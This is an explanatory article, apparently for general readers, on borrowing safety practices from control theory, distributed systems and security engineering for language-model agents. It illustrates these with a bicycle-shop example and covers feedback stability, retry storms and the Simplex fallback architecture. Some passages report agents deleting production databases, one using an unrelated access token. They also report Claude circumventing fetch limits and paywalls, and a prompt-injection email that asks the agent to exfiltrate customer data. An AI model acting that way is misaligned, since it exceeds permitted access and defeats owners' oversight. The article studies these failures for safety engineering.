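# Safety practices from control theory, distributed systems and security engineering applied to autonomous software

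## What autonomous software is and what a safety guarantee assumes

Autonomous software chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The term covers old programs as simple as the one in a heating thermostat, as well as the language model agents that companies now use to write code, answer customers and run servers. Engineers had to make automatic systems safe long before language models existed. Control engineers kept aircraft and chemical plants steady, builders of distributed systems kept services running on computers that crash, and security engineers limited what intruders and hostile programs could do. All of them worked with parts that nobody could fully trust, and much current work on agent safety borrows their practices. Each practice comes with a guarantee that depends on assumptions an agent may not meet.

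### From a thermostat to an agent

A thermostat program switches the heating on when the temperature falls below 19.5 degrees and off when it rises above 20.5. The program is autonomous because nobody approves the switching, but it has only two actions, and its author could list in advance every situation in which it will take either one.

An automatic scaler, common in cloud computing, has a little more freedom to act. It measures how busy a group of servers is, rents more when the load rises and gives some back when it falls. Its rule might be to aim for 60 percent load with at least two servers and at most twenty. The scaler spends money, and its owner may not foresee how many servers it will run at a given time, but the number will always be between two and twenty.

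A language-model agent has a much larger range of possible actions. An agent is autonomous software in which a language model repeatedly picks a tool call (a request to run a program with particular inputs), receives the result and picks the next. If one of the tools is a shell, the text interface through which administrators operate a computer, the possible actions include every command a person could type there.

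*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines a system as autonomous if it acts without outside intervention under a fixed rule, and as having agency to the extent that it can change the rule while running. The paper's scale has five levels. On the first, the rule is fixed. On the second, the software adjusts the rule's parameters. On the third, it switches among ready-made strategies and tools, on the fourth it rearranges the tools into new workflows, and on the fifth it revises its own objectives. The thermostat is on the first level, a scaler that learns the daily pattern of demand would be on the second, and an agent with a shell easily reaches the fourth.

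Take a company of twelve people that sells bicycle parts online and has no system administrator. It gives the job to an agent with a shell on the company's rented cloud servers, a deployment tool that puts new versions of the shop's software into service, access to the database of orders and customers, and a mailbox that receives alerts, supplier mail and complaints. One morning the owner types that the shop is slow and asks the agent to fix it. What follows is a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex:

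1. An ordinary program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the owner's request.
2. The program sends the prompt to the model, which generates either a final message to the owner or a tool call, for example a shell command that lists the busiest processes.
3. If it is a tool call, the program runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The program sends the whole, longer prompt to the model again, and so on until the model generates a message with no tool call in it.

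One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the full conversation with every query. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), the program replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it grows too long. The program also executes every command, so the model never accesses the servers directly, which gives engineers a place to add checks. One drawback is that the owner's request, the output of commands and the body of a stranger's e-mail all end up in the same prompt.

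### Faults, failures and conditional guarantees

The usual terms for describing how a system goes wrong come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is wrong service that someone sees from outside. Suppose one of the shop's old clean-up scripts names the live database instead of the test database. That mistake is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When somebody runs the script, it deletes the live database's tables, and their absence is an error. The shop fails if customers then find an empty catalogue, but a spare copy of the data that took over in time would prevent this. Failures can also spread between systems, because a failed database is an external fault for the website that depends on it.

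A program can meet its specification exactly and still let its users down because the specification was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, and add that people may recognise it only by its consequences. This is a common risk for an agent, whose whole specification may be one sentence from a busy owner.

Safety, in this vocabulary, is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, and safety engineers have mostly had accidents in mind. Security is the absence of unauthorised access to a system or unauthorised handling of it, so it assumes an adversary. If one input in a million makes a program misbehave, the program will probably receive that input by accident late or never, but an adversary will look for it and send it on purpose. *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) stresses that reliability is different from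 both. A job that deletes the wrong table every night is reliable but unsafe, while an agent that stops at every doubt gets little done but harms almost nothing.

A safety guarantee is conditional. If the listed assumptions hold, the unwanted event cannot happen, or has at most a stated probability. Suppose the shop's scaler never runs more than 20 servers and each costs 2 dollars an hour. Then the server bill cannot exceed 40 dollars an hour, provided that the price doesn't change, the scaler's limit has no bug, and nothing else rents servers. If the agent is given a shell with the company's cloud account, it can rent servers directly, and the bill has no upper bound even though the scaler's limit still works. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of gap a lack of "fault assumption coverage", meaning that the faults that occur in operation are not the ones the designers assumed.

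Theorems in control theory have the same form. One by Eslami and Yu concerns a controller that adjusts its parameters while switching between modes of operation. They assume that in each mode, with the parameters held fixed, a measure of the deviation from the target shrinks at a rate of at least γ. They also assume that adjusting the parameters can increase this measure at a rate of at most Lρ, where ρ bounds the speed of adjustment and L bounds the measure's sensitivity to it. If γ > Lρ and the switches are rare enough on average, the system stays stable. The condition has to cover both adjusting and switching because they can destabilise the system together even when each is harmless alone. For an agent working in a shell, it is hard even to define γ.

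Training gives a looser assurance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if developers train a model never to do a particular thing, the resulting guarantee is statistical and depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. An error rate of one in a thousand tool calls, measured on ordinary work, is not an estimate of the error rate when an attacker writes some of the inputs.

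### Four meanings of "predictable"

People who worry about agents often call them unpredictable, which can mean that they lack any of four properties. A program can have some of these without the others. It is *deterministic* if the same input always gives the same output. It is *specified* if someone has written down what counts as correct. It is *modelled* if someone can forecast its response within known bounds without running it. It is *fixed in purpose* if its owner knows its tasks beforehand.

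A program that uses electrical noise to imitate a die is not deterministic, but its specification fits on one line (each face comes up with probability one sixth, whatever came before). Its results over many rolls are also highly predictable. In 6,000 rolls, the probability that the number of sixes will lie between 900 and 1,100 is above 99.9 percent. The program will never do anything except produce numbers from one to six.

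A language model can give different answers to the same question even when random sampling is switched off. Normally the software around a model draws each next token, a word or piece of a word, at random from the likely candidates. Without sampling, it always takes the most likely one, so identical questions should get identical answers. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, a large open model, Qwen3-235B, produced 80 different texts when asked 1,000 times without sampling to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

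The cause is that computers round as they add, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a shared server, that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. Once the experimenters made the arithmetic independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time to process a batch from 26 seconds to 42.

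So determinism is available to anyone who will pay for it, and it brings none of the other three properties along.

| | Deterministic | Specified | Modelled | Fixed in purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat program | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Die program with a noise source | no | yes | yes, as frequencies | yes |
| Language model, no sampling, arithmetic fixed | yes | no | loosely | no |

The model's weights determine its output, but nobody has written down the right response to "the shop is slow". Forecasts of what the model will do are also poor. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on web research and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, with sampling turned off where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every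 run. Many also did worse when the experimenters reworded the instructions, though most coped well with broken tools. The latest models did only modestly better. The score for consistency of outcome is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails gets the highest score, so consistency alone doesn't show that an agent works.

An agent's behavior is partly predictable. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports on 1,140 runs of six older models with sampling on. Repeated runs of the same task scored 0.87 for similarity in the sequence of tools and 0.69 for similarity in the inputs to those tools, where 1 means identical. On vague requests, the input score fell to 0.52. The differences in inputs did no harm in that benchmark because they were mostly in spelling and phrasing. In a shell, such differences could do more harm, because the input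 may be the name of a database to delete.

Purpose is the hardest of the four to specify. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app, whose developer knows what it is for and can request permissions to match. An agent has no fixed program to examine beforehand. Its user may first ask it to comment on an issue in a software project, which requires write access, and a minute later to summarise the same issue, which requires only read access.

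### What can go wrong at the bicycle shop

An agent can do damage by accident. It may mistake the live servers for the test servers, restart the payment service at noon, or send a half-written apology to every customer. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a course provider, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data. An agent can also repeat work it has already finished. In tests by Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), reported in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, an agent calculated an average profit correctly, then kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns. If the repeated call rents a server, each repetition costs money. The tests used only four tasks and models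 that are now old, so they show that such loops occur but not how often.

Averages are a poor guide to safety because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes, most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score for that reason.

Manipulation requires an outsider, such as someone who writes to the shop's mailbox posing as a supplier and includes a line telling the reader to forward the customer table to a certain address. If the agent complies, the attack is a prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The attacker needs no password and often little technical skill. The agent cannot ignore every instruction it reads, because it has to learn how to use a tool from the tool's documentation.

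The last kind of trouble comes from the agent's pursuit of its task. Suppose the owner has asked for a faster shop, a command fails for lack of permission, and the agent could finish the job with an administrator's password left in a forgotten file. Something close to this happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*, a security vendor's summary, a coding agent hit a barrier while working in a test environment and used an access token made for an unrelated job to delete a storage volume, which also erased the production database and its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, while an article filed as AI Incident Database's *Report 7167* (2026)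 says the incident ended well thanks to the cloud provider.

It is hard to tell how much of this was pursuit of a goal and how much was a mistake. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that when the founder asked the agent to explain itself, its reply mentioned skipped checks and a wrong guess about which environment the command would affect. A model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weaker evidence than a log. It is more certain that the agent had production-level access. Explicit prohibitions have not always prevented such deletions. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

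Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes clearer cases of an agent going around an obstacle. Its model Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal. Earlier in 2026, Claude models had taken more serious offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. There too, Anthropic found that everything the models did was part of an attempt to solve the assigned exercise, though in some cases they tried to stop the task. An agent can do damage of this kind without any goal beyond the one its user gave it.

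Control engineering, distributed systems and security engineering developed to handle different problems. Control engineers worried about gusts, worn valves, late measurements, and machines that respond differently from the equations. Builders of distributed systems worried about crashes, lost messages and copies of the same data that no longer agree, while security engineers assumed an opponent who studies the defences. These concerns already overlapped by 2004, when Avižienis and colleagues observed in their taxonomy of faults that dependability researchers had come to see accidental faults as only part of their problem, and that security researchers had had to look beyond secrecy. None of the three fields had much reason to consider software that bypasses a security control to finish its assigned task. The taxonomy's class of deliberate, nonmalicious faults fits this behaviour, though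 its examples are human operators, such as someone who knowingly breaks a procedure without realising what damage may follow.

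## Correcting errors by feedback

Feedback means measuring a result, comparing it with a target and acting on the difference. The bicycle shop's scaler works this way, and so does the shop's agent when it reads the output of one command before picking the next. Engineers used feedback long before they had a theory of it. Eighteenth-century steam engines had governors, pairs of spinning weights that swung outward as the engine sped up and so closed the steam valve. Some governors held the speed steady, but others made the engine repeatedly race and slow down even though no part of the governor had broken.

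In *On Governors* (1868), James Clerk Maxwell explained when a governor returns an engine to its steady speed. He wrote equations for small deviations from that speed. Their solutions are sums of terms that grow or shrink exponentially, and the deviation dies out only if every term shrinks. Control engineers call a system stable if its deviations die out. Stability depends on the engine and governor together, so inspecting either one alone cannot establish it.

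### Loop gain and sensitivity

The next advance came from the telephone industry. A line across a continent needs many amplifiers in a row, and each one distorts the signal a little. Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier* gives an example in which a single amplifier has a distortion of 1 percent and a chain of 100 has 74 percent. In August 1927, Harold Black, who worked on the problem at what became Bell Laboratories, thought of reducing the distortion by building an amplifier with far more amplification than necessary and feeding part of the output back to the input with its sign reversed.

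Suppose the vacuum tubes multiply a signal by μ = 10,000, and a simple circuit subtracts β = 1/100 of the output from the input. The whole amplifier then multiplies its input by

μ / (1 + μβ) = 10,000 / 101 ≈ 99.0.

If the tubes age and lose half their amplification, the amplifier's overall gain becomes 5,000 / 51 ≈ 98.0, so a 50 percent loss in the tubes reduces the overall gain by only about 1 percent. The product μβ, here 100, is the loop gain *L*, the factor by which a signal is multiplied in one trip round the loop. The sensitivity *S* = 1/(1 + *L*) is the share of a disturbance that remains after feedback, here about 1 percent.

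Feedback does not correct errors in the feedback circuit itself, which measures the output. If β is wrong by 1 percent, so that the circuit subtracts 1.01 hundredths of the output, the amplification falls to 10,000 / 102, or 98.0, the same as when the tubes lose half their power. A system that uses feedback therefore depends more on the accuracy of its measurement than on the accuracy of the part being corrected.

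Black waited more than nine years for a US patent. According to Åström, the patent office cited papers claiming that an output could not be connected back to the input unless the loop gain was below one. Harry Nyquist, a colleague of Black's, was also puzzled. If each trip round the loop multiplies a signal by −10, the successive contributions are 1, −10, 100 and so on, which suggests that the output should grow without limit. But each contribution takes time to build up, and at any moment most of the large ones have barely begun. Nyquist worked out the true sum and published a test for stability in 1932.

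The test treats *L* as a complex number that varies with frequency, because a loop amplifies and delays a signal. At *L* = −1, a wave returns at full strength and in step with itself, so it can continue without any input. The denominator of *S* is zero there. For a system that is stable without feedback, the curve that *L* traces as the frequency rises must not circle −1. The closer the curve passes to −1, the smaller the modelling error that would make the loop unstable.

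### A scaler that reacts late

A delay is enough to turn a sound correction into a harmful one. Let *e*(*t*) be the shop's shortfall of servers at minute *t*, with a negative number meaning too many. Each minute the scaler adds *k* times the shortfall it saw *d* minutes ago, because measurements arrive late and new servers take time to start. While demand stays constant,

*e*(*t*+1) = *e*(*t*) − *k*·*e*(*t*−*d*).

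Say that demand jumps at minute 0 and leaves the shop 8 servers short:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1.5, no delay | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| *k* = 0.5, delay of 1 minute | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| *k* = 1.5, delay of 1 minute | 8 | 8 | −4 | −16 | −10 | 14 | 29 |

With no delay, a correction of one and a half times the shortfall overshoots and then settles, but a one-minute delay keeps it from settling. At minute 2, the shop already has 4 servers too many, but the scaler rents 12 more because it is still responding to the 8 that were missing at minute 1.

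The error dies out only if *k* is positive and below 2·sin(π/(2(2*d*+1))). That limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one minute and about 0.62 with two. It is the value of *k* at which an oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting *e*(*t*) = *z*^*t*, where *z* is a complex number of size one and angle ω, gives *k* = *z*^*d*·(1 − *z*). Because *k* is real and positive, the angles of *z*^*d* and 1 − *z* must cancel, which first happens at ω = π/(2*d*+1). Since *z*^*d* has size one, *k* equals the size of 1 − *z*, which is 2·sin(ω/2), and this gives the limit. At the limit, the error oscillates with a period of 2(2*d*+1) minutes, which is 6 minutes for a one-minute delay.

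The shop's scaler would never reach the larger numbers in the table, because its rule keeps it between 2 and 20 servers. Instead, it would alternate between too few servers and too many, so the owner would lose customers in one minute and pay for idle servers in another. A smaller *k* prevents this but slows the response to a real surge.

### Bode's integral and two unstable aircraft

Hendrik Bode, also at Bell Laboratories, found that better design cannot remove this kind of trade-off. For a stable plant (the system that a controller acts on and measures), the logarithm of the sensitivity adds up to zero over all frequencies:

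∫ ln|*S*(*j*ω)| dω = 0, with ω running from 0 to infinity.

Feedback reduces errors at frequencies where ln|*S*| is negative and increases them where it is positive. If the plant is unstable, the right-hand side is π times the sum of the growth rates of its unstable motions, so the increase outweighs the reduction. The result holds for every stabilising controller, provided the system is linear and the loop gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies.

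Stein (2003) treats the integral as a conservation law, like conservation of energy, and calls the conserved quantity "dirt". A designer can move the dirt around, as a ditch digger does, but can't get rid of any. Stein argues that all the dirt has to fit below the available bandwidth, the frequency up to which real hardware is predictable. Spreading it over infinitely many frequencies in a layer too thin to matter would require precise control of the loop at all of them.

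The X-29, a research aircraft with wings swept forward, was violently unstable at low speeds. Any deviation in pitch grew at a rate of about 6 per second, which means that it doubled every 0.12 seconds. Stein puts the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and the range in which the pilot needed good performance at 3. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, derives the formula behind Stein's estimate. The lowest possible peak of *S* is

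exp((π·6 + 3) / 40) ≈ 1.73.

Disturbances at the worst frequencies would therefore come out at least 1.73 times larger than without feedback. With that much amplification, Stein's idealised design could tolerate at most 35 degrees of unexpected lag, short of the 45 the military usually required. Several teams argued for years over who was designing badly before they accepted that nobody could meet the requirement. The aircraft flew only because its sponsors relaxed the specification, and it then completed 374 flights without incident.

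Grauer, an engineer at NASA, later checked the calculation against detailed models of the aircraft and confirmed the figure of 40, but found a different cause. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer traced it mainly to the actuators, which move the control surfaces, in combination with the control program. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the design, and Grauer recommends setting actual requirements by detailed simulation rather than by the simple formula.

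The same arithmetic assumes that the control surfaces move as fast as the controller commands. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing in February 1989 because its controller commanded faster movement than the actuators could deliver. Corrections arrived late, as in the scaler example, and the oscillations grew. Engineers redesigned the control program, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993 before another redesign succeeded. Stein generalizes that an unstable plant under limited control is stable only locally, meaning that it recovers from small disturbances but not from sufficiently large ones.

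### Controllers that adjust themselves

A fixed controller has to work in every condition the plant will meet. An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs, which is attractive for an aircraft that flies both in dense air and at the edge of space. One of the three X-15 rocket planes had such a controller. It raised its gain until it detected a slight, continual oscillation, and used the size of that oscillation to estimate the highest gain the aircraft could tolerate.

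On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams was flying that plane at five times the speed of sound when it entered a spin. He got out of the spin but went into a steep dive. The controller should have reduced the gain as the air thickened, but it had settled into a large oscillation that prevented this. The pitching grew until the plane broke up, and Adams died. Investigators attributed the original loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with an electrical disturbance adding to his workload. The adaptive controller was one of several causes, but it failed when Adams might still have recovered.

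By 1980 theorists had proved that certain adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that the designer's equations had the same form as the real plant. In the following years, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that these controllers could become unstable when that assumption was false. In their best-known example, the designer's model describes a plant with one slow response, but the real plant also has a fast one. A controller with a fixed gain can easily remain stable, since the real loop is stable for any feedback gain up to about 17. The adaptive controller, however, kept changing its gain as long as there was any error. A small, persistent disturbance meant there was always some error, so in simulation the gain drifted upward until it passed the limit. The loop could appear healthy for a long time before it failed. Later designs stop adapting when the error is small, or keep the parameters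 within fixed bounds.

### Retry storms and metastable failures

Cloud services contain many feedback loops, and often nobody designed them as such. A program that gets no answer sends its request again, which is sensible if a message was lost but makes a slow server even slower.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate this in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, with a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and clients that send 30 and retry any request that has waited 4 steps. If a surge builds up a queue shorter than about 140 requests, the server still reaches each one within 4 steps, so no client retries, and the queue shrinks by 5 per step once the surge is over. In a longer queue, each request produces at least one retry before it is answered. The server then receives at least 60 messages per step but can handle only 35, so the queue keeps growing even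 after the surge ends, and the longer waits cause more retries.

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson and colleagues named this general pattern "metastable failure". Such a failure continues after its trigger is gone because a loop inside the system sustains it. According to Brooker (2021), they consider the loop the root cause, since many different triggers can start the same loop.

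Such failures are rare but damaging. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports, which Huang numbered at more than 600 in a talk (2022). They describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one case from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration, were about 45 percent of the triggers. Outages lasted from an hour and a half to three days. The reports often lacked detail and covered only incidents serious enough to publish, so the survey is better evidence of how these failures work than of how common they are. Amazon employees write in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) that retries, health checks and similar mechanisms do prevent or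 limit the vast majority of failures.

Operators often accept the risk for efficiency. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. If a cache of recent answers handles 90 percent of requests, the service can take 3,000 per second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

In Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, several automatic systems made matters worse in turn. According to Amazon, the trouble began with a program that maintains the network addresses of its database service, DynamoDB. One copy of the program ran late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated lists, deleted that one, so other software in the region could no longer find the database. Engineers repaired this in under three hours, but by then the system that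 manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its records of which servers it could use. It tried to renew all the records at once, which took so long that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. The system stopped making progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

New virtual servers then started before their network settings had reached them. They alternately failed and passed health checks, so an automatic process repeatedly removed and restored capacity. The engineers stopped this oscillation by turning the process off. Each of these programs served a sensible purpose, but much of the damage occurred because they acted on late information.

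Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that metastable failure is essentially a case of components that are each stable on their own destabilising one another. They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers oscillated without any overload. To stop a retry storm, they recommend that the server handle original requests before retries. The storm then cannot sustain itself, and customers avoid the extra wait caused by the usual remedy, which is to space retries further and further apart. Circuit breakers, which stop all retries for a while, are a cruder way to break the same feedback loop.

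### Agents as controllers

An agent that runs servers is a controller too, and it can change much more than one number. Besides the condition γ > *L*ρ (where this *L* is not the loop gain), the stability theorem of Eslami and Yu sets an exact limit on how often the agent may switch strategies. If one switch can multiply the measure of deviation by at most ν, the average time between switches must exceed

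ln ν / (γ − *L*ρ).

Suppose the deviation shrinks at a rate of γ = 0.5 per minute and each change of strategy can double the deviation. If the adjustments an agent makes as it learns lower that rate by 0.1 per minute, the agent has to wait at least 1.7 minutes on average between changes of strategy. If they lower it by 0.4, the minimum average wait is 6.9 minutes. An agent that learns quickly therefore has to change its strategy less often. Delay reduces the same margin, so slow tool calls and long stretches of reasoning also leave less room for changes of strategy. When several agents share the work, none of them can check alone how much of the margin they have used in total.

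One way to keep switches apart is to use two thresholds, as the thermostat does with 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. If the room's temperature changes by at most 0.1 degrees a minute, at least ten minutes must pass between switches. For a language model, Eslami and Yu propose an ordinary program that accepts the model's decisions only when they stay within such limits. Control engineers use similar programs, called safety filters, to check individual actions.

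Eslami and Yu acknowledge that these quantities may be hard to bound for a language model. Nobody knows ν, for example, when the shop's agent makes a decision such as moving the database to another machine. Eslami and Yu also acknowledge that their theorem leaves out errors in interpreting language. Their condition is stricter than necessary, so a system that violates it may still be stable. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, finds that stability is still largely unanalysed for systems in which language models trigger changes of mode.

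*Stable Agentic Control* (2026) avoids the problem by restricting what the agent can choose. Its agents configure the security software on a company's computers while an attacker tries to get through. They analyse the situation with conventional, deterministic tools and pick each action from a finite catalogue, which the software enforces. The researchers proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded deviation for any controller that picks from the catalogue, even one that picks at random.

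In tests with recorded attack and defence data, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cut the attacker's expected payoff by 59 percent compared with a simple fixed strategy, with identical results in all 40 runs. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 defended less well but stayed within the proven bounds. The certificate therefore guarantees stability, but the quality of the defence depends on the model. The proof also assumes that the attacker, like the agent, chooses moves from a catalogue. This assumption is stronger for the attacker, because the company can enforce the agent's catalogue but an attacker can invent a new move.

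*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) applies a comparable division of labour to ventilating a dairy barn. Each small language-model agent handles one measured quantity, and in one version of the system fixed rules resolve every conflict between agents, regardless of what the models output. A four-day simulation is modest evidence, but process engineers apply the same principle to conventional controllers. Neither design helps with an agent that can run shell commands.

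### Self-correction with and without an outside signal

An agent can check a program it has written by running it and reading the error message, or by rereading the code and judging whether it looks right. When it rereads the code, the model that measures the error is the one that made it. By the logic of Black's amplifier, feedback cannot remove a mistake that the model repeats when it checks.

In 2023, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues compared correction with and without outside feedback. They asked GPT-4 to solve school mathematics problems, then to review its answers and improve them. Accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after a second, because the model changed correct answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. With the older GPT-3.5, they also told the model when an answer was wrong, and accuracy rose from 75.9 percent to 84.3. This comparison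 overstates the benefit of outside feedback, because the feedback came from an answer key, which few real tasks have, and prevented the model from revising correct answers.

Those models are now old, and training has since improved self-correction. Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that a second attempt lowered a Gemini model's accuracy on harder mathematics problems by 11.2 percentage points before special training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. In 2025 Ken Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. The 14 models, none of them trained for long reasoning, were much worse at correcting the error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. The models evidently knew enough to detect and correct the error but needed a prompt to do so.

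A model's review of its own work can be useful, though how useful depends on the model and the task. A test result or a measurement from outside is better evidence where one exists. The shop's agent can measure whether pages load faster after a change, but it has no comparable way to check whether an apology to an angry customer was appropriate.

### When the measurement is a proxy

An outside signal helps only as far as it measures what the owner cares about. In control theory, this limit follows from *S* + *T* = 1, where *S* is the share of a disturbance that remains in the result, *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*) is the share of a measurement error that passes into it, and *L* is the loop gain. High loop gain makes *S* nearly zero and *T* nearly one, so a loop that suppresses disturbances well also reproduces its sensor's errors almost in full.

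Suppose the owner asks the agent to keep the average page load time under 300 milliseconds. Error pages load quickly, so a change that breaks half the shop could bring the average down. The loop would be stable, with the measured time settling below the target, while sales collapsed. A measurement can also look healthy during a retry storm, and Brooker describes systems in this state as "down but up". The server in the simulation handles its full 35 messages per step throughout, so a gauge of messages handled would show a busy, healthy machine, although much of its work is answering requests it has already answered.

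The gravest example is the Chernobyl accident of 1986, as described by Stein. In preparation for a test, the reactor was running at 200 megawatts of heat, far below the permitted minimum of 700. At low power it was unstable, because more steam in the core strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. An automatic controller held the power at 200 megawatts, but the operators were pumping in too much water, which removed the steam and weakened the reaction. Withdrawing control rods made up for this and kept the power reading steady, but it also used up the means of controlling the reactor, leaving six to eight rods in the core when the rules required at least 30.

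When the test began and steam built up, the controller drove in its available rods at full speed. They were too few and too slow, and the power rose to an estimated hundred times the reactor's rating. Stein's account relies on early information, and he describes it as very simplified. Later investigators found that a design flaw in the rods made the reaction stronger as they first entered the core, so limited control was not the only problem. Still, the regulated quantity did not show how close the reactor had come to leaving its safe set, the states from which some course of action can still avoid failure. Stein also faults the designers, who prohibited operation at low power on paper but installed no reliable hardware to enforce the rule.

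## A simple verified fallback for a complex controller

At Chernobyl, the power reading stayed steady until the automatic controller no longer had enough rods to stop a surge. One way to avoid this kind of failure is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one and lets the complex one act only while the simple one could still recover the system. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) proposed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade the software of industrial plants without endangering the plants.

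### A fast sorter that nobody has verified

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with the task of sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program, bubble sort, is correct, but can't prove the same of a faster and more complicated one. The system can still use the fast program safely:

1. The fast program runs in a virtual machine of its own. It can reach the list only through a small verified module, which lets it reorder items but not change, add or delete them.
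2. A timer limits how long it may take.
3. If it finishes in time, the verified module reads through the result once to check that the items are in order.
4. If they are, the system delivers the result. If they are not, or if the time has run out, bubble sort does the job.

The answer is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting. The longest possible delay is the timer's limit plus the time for the check and one bubble sort. The method works because checking is much easier than sorting. For a million items, the check needs about a million comparisons, while bubble sort may need 500 billion. Without the restriction in step 1, a program that returned a million zeros would pass the check.

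Few control problems come with such a check. Nobody can be certain, for example, that a particular movement of an aircraft's rudder is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the aircraft would still be in a state that the simple controller can stabilise. The system rejects any command that might take the aircraft out of those states and accepts every other command.

The Boeing 777 has two controllers of this kind. Boeing wrote the normal controller for the 777, and it gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope where the secondary one could stabilise it. New autopilots still fail. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* attributes the crash of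 a prototype military drone in April 2026 to a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

### What the fallback needs

The guarantee depends on three conditions that Sha lists. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the switch between them. The simple part must always get to run before its deadline. It must also work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed, starting from any state in which it takes over.

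In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran a neural-network controller under Linux, which they treated as untrustworthy, and put the simple controller, the monitor, the sensors and the motors under a separate operating system on the same chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer among several operating systems, kept the two apart and limited the delay in passing messages between them. For one of their two test machines, a pendulum balanced upright, they calculated the region from which the simple controller would certainly bring it back to balance. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the pendulum leaves that region. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable, which is why Eslami and Yu's theorem includes a limit on switching.

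Some fallbacks are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification. Before the complex controller may proceed, the system checks that a specific sequence of commands would lead to safety, and it keeps the last sequence that passed.

Interest in the idea has grown as developers put language models in vehicles and robots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for such machines, in which a verified controller can take over from the learned one.

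### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

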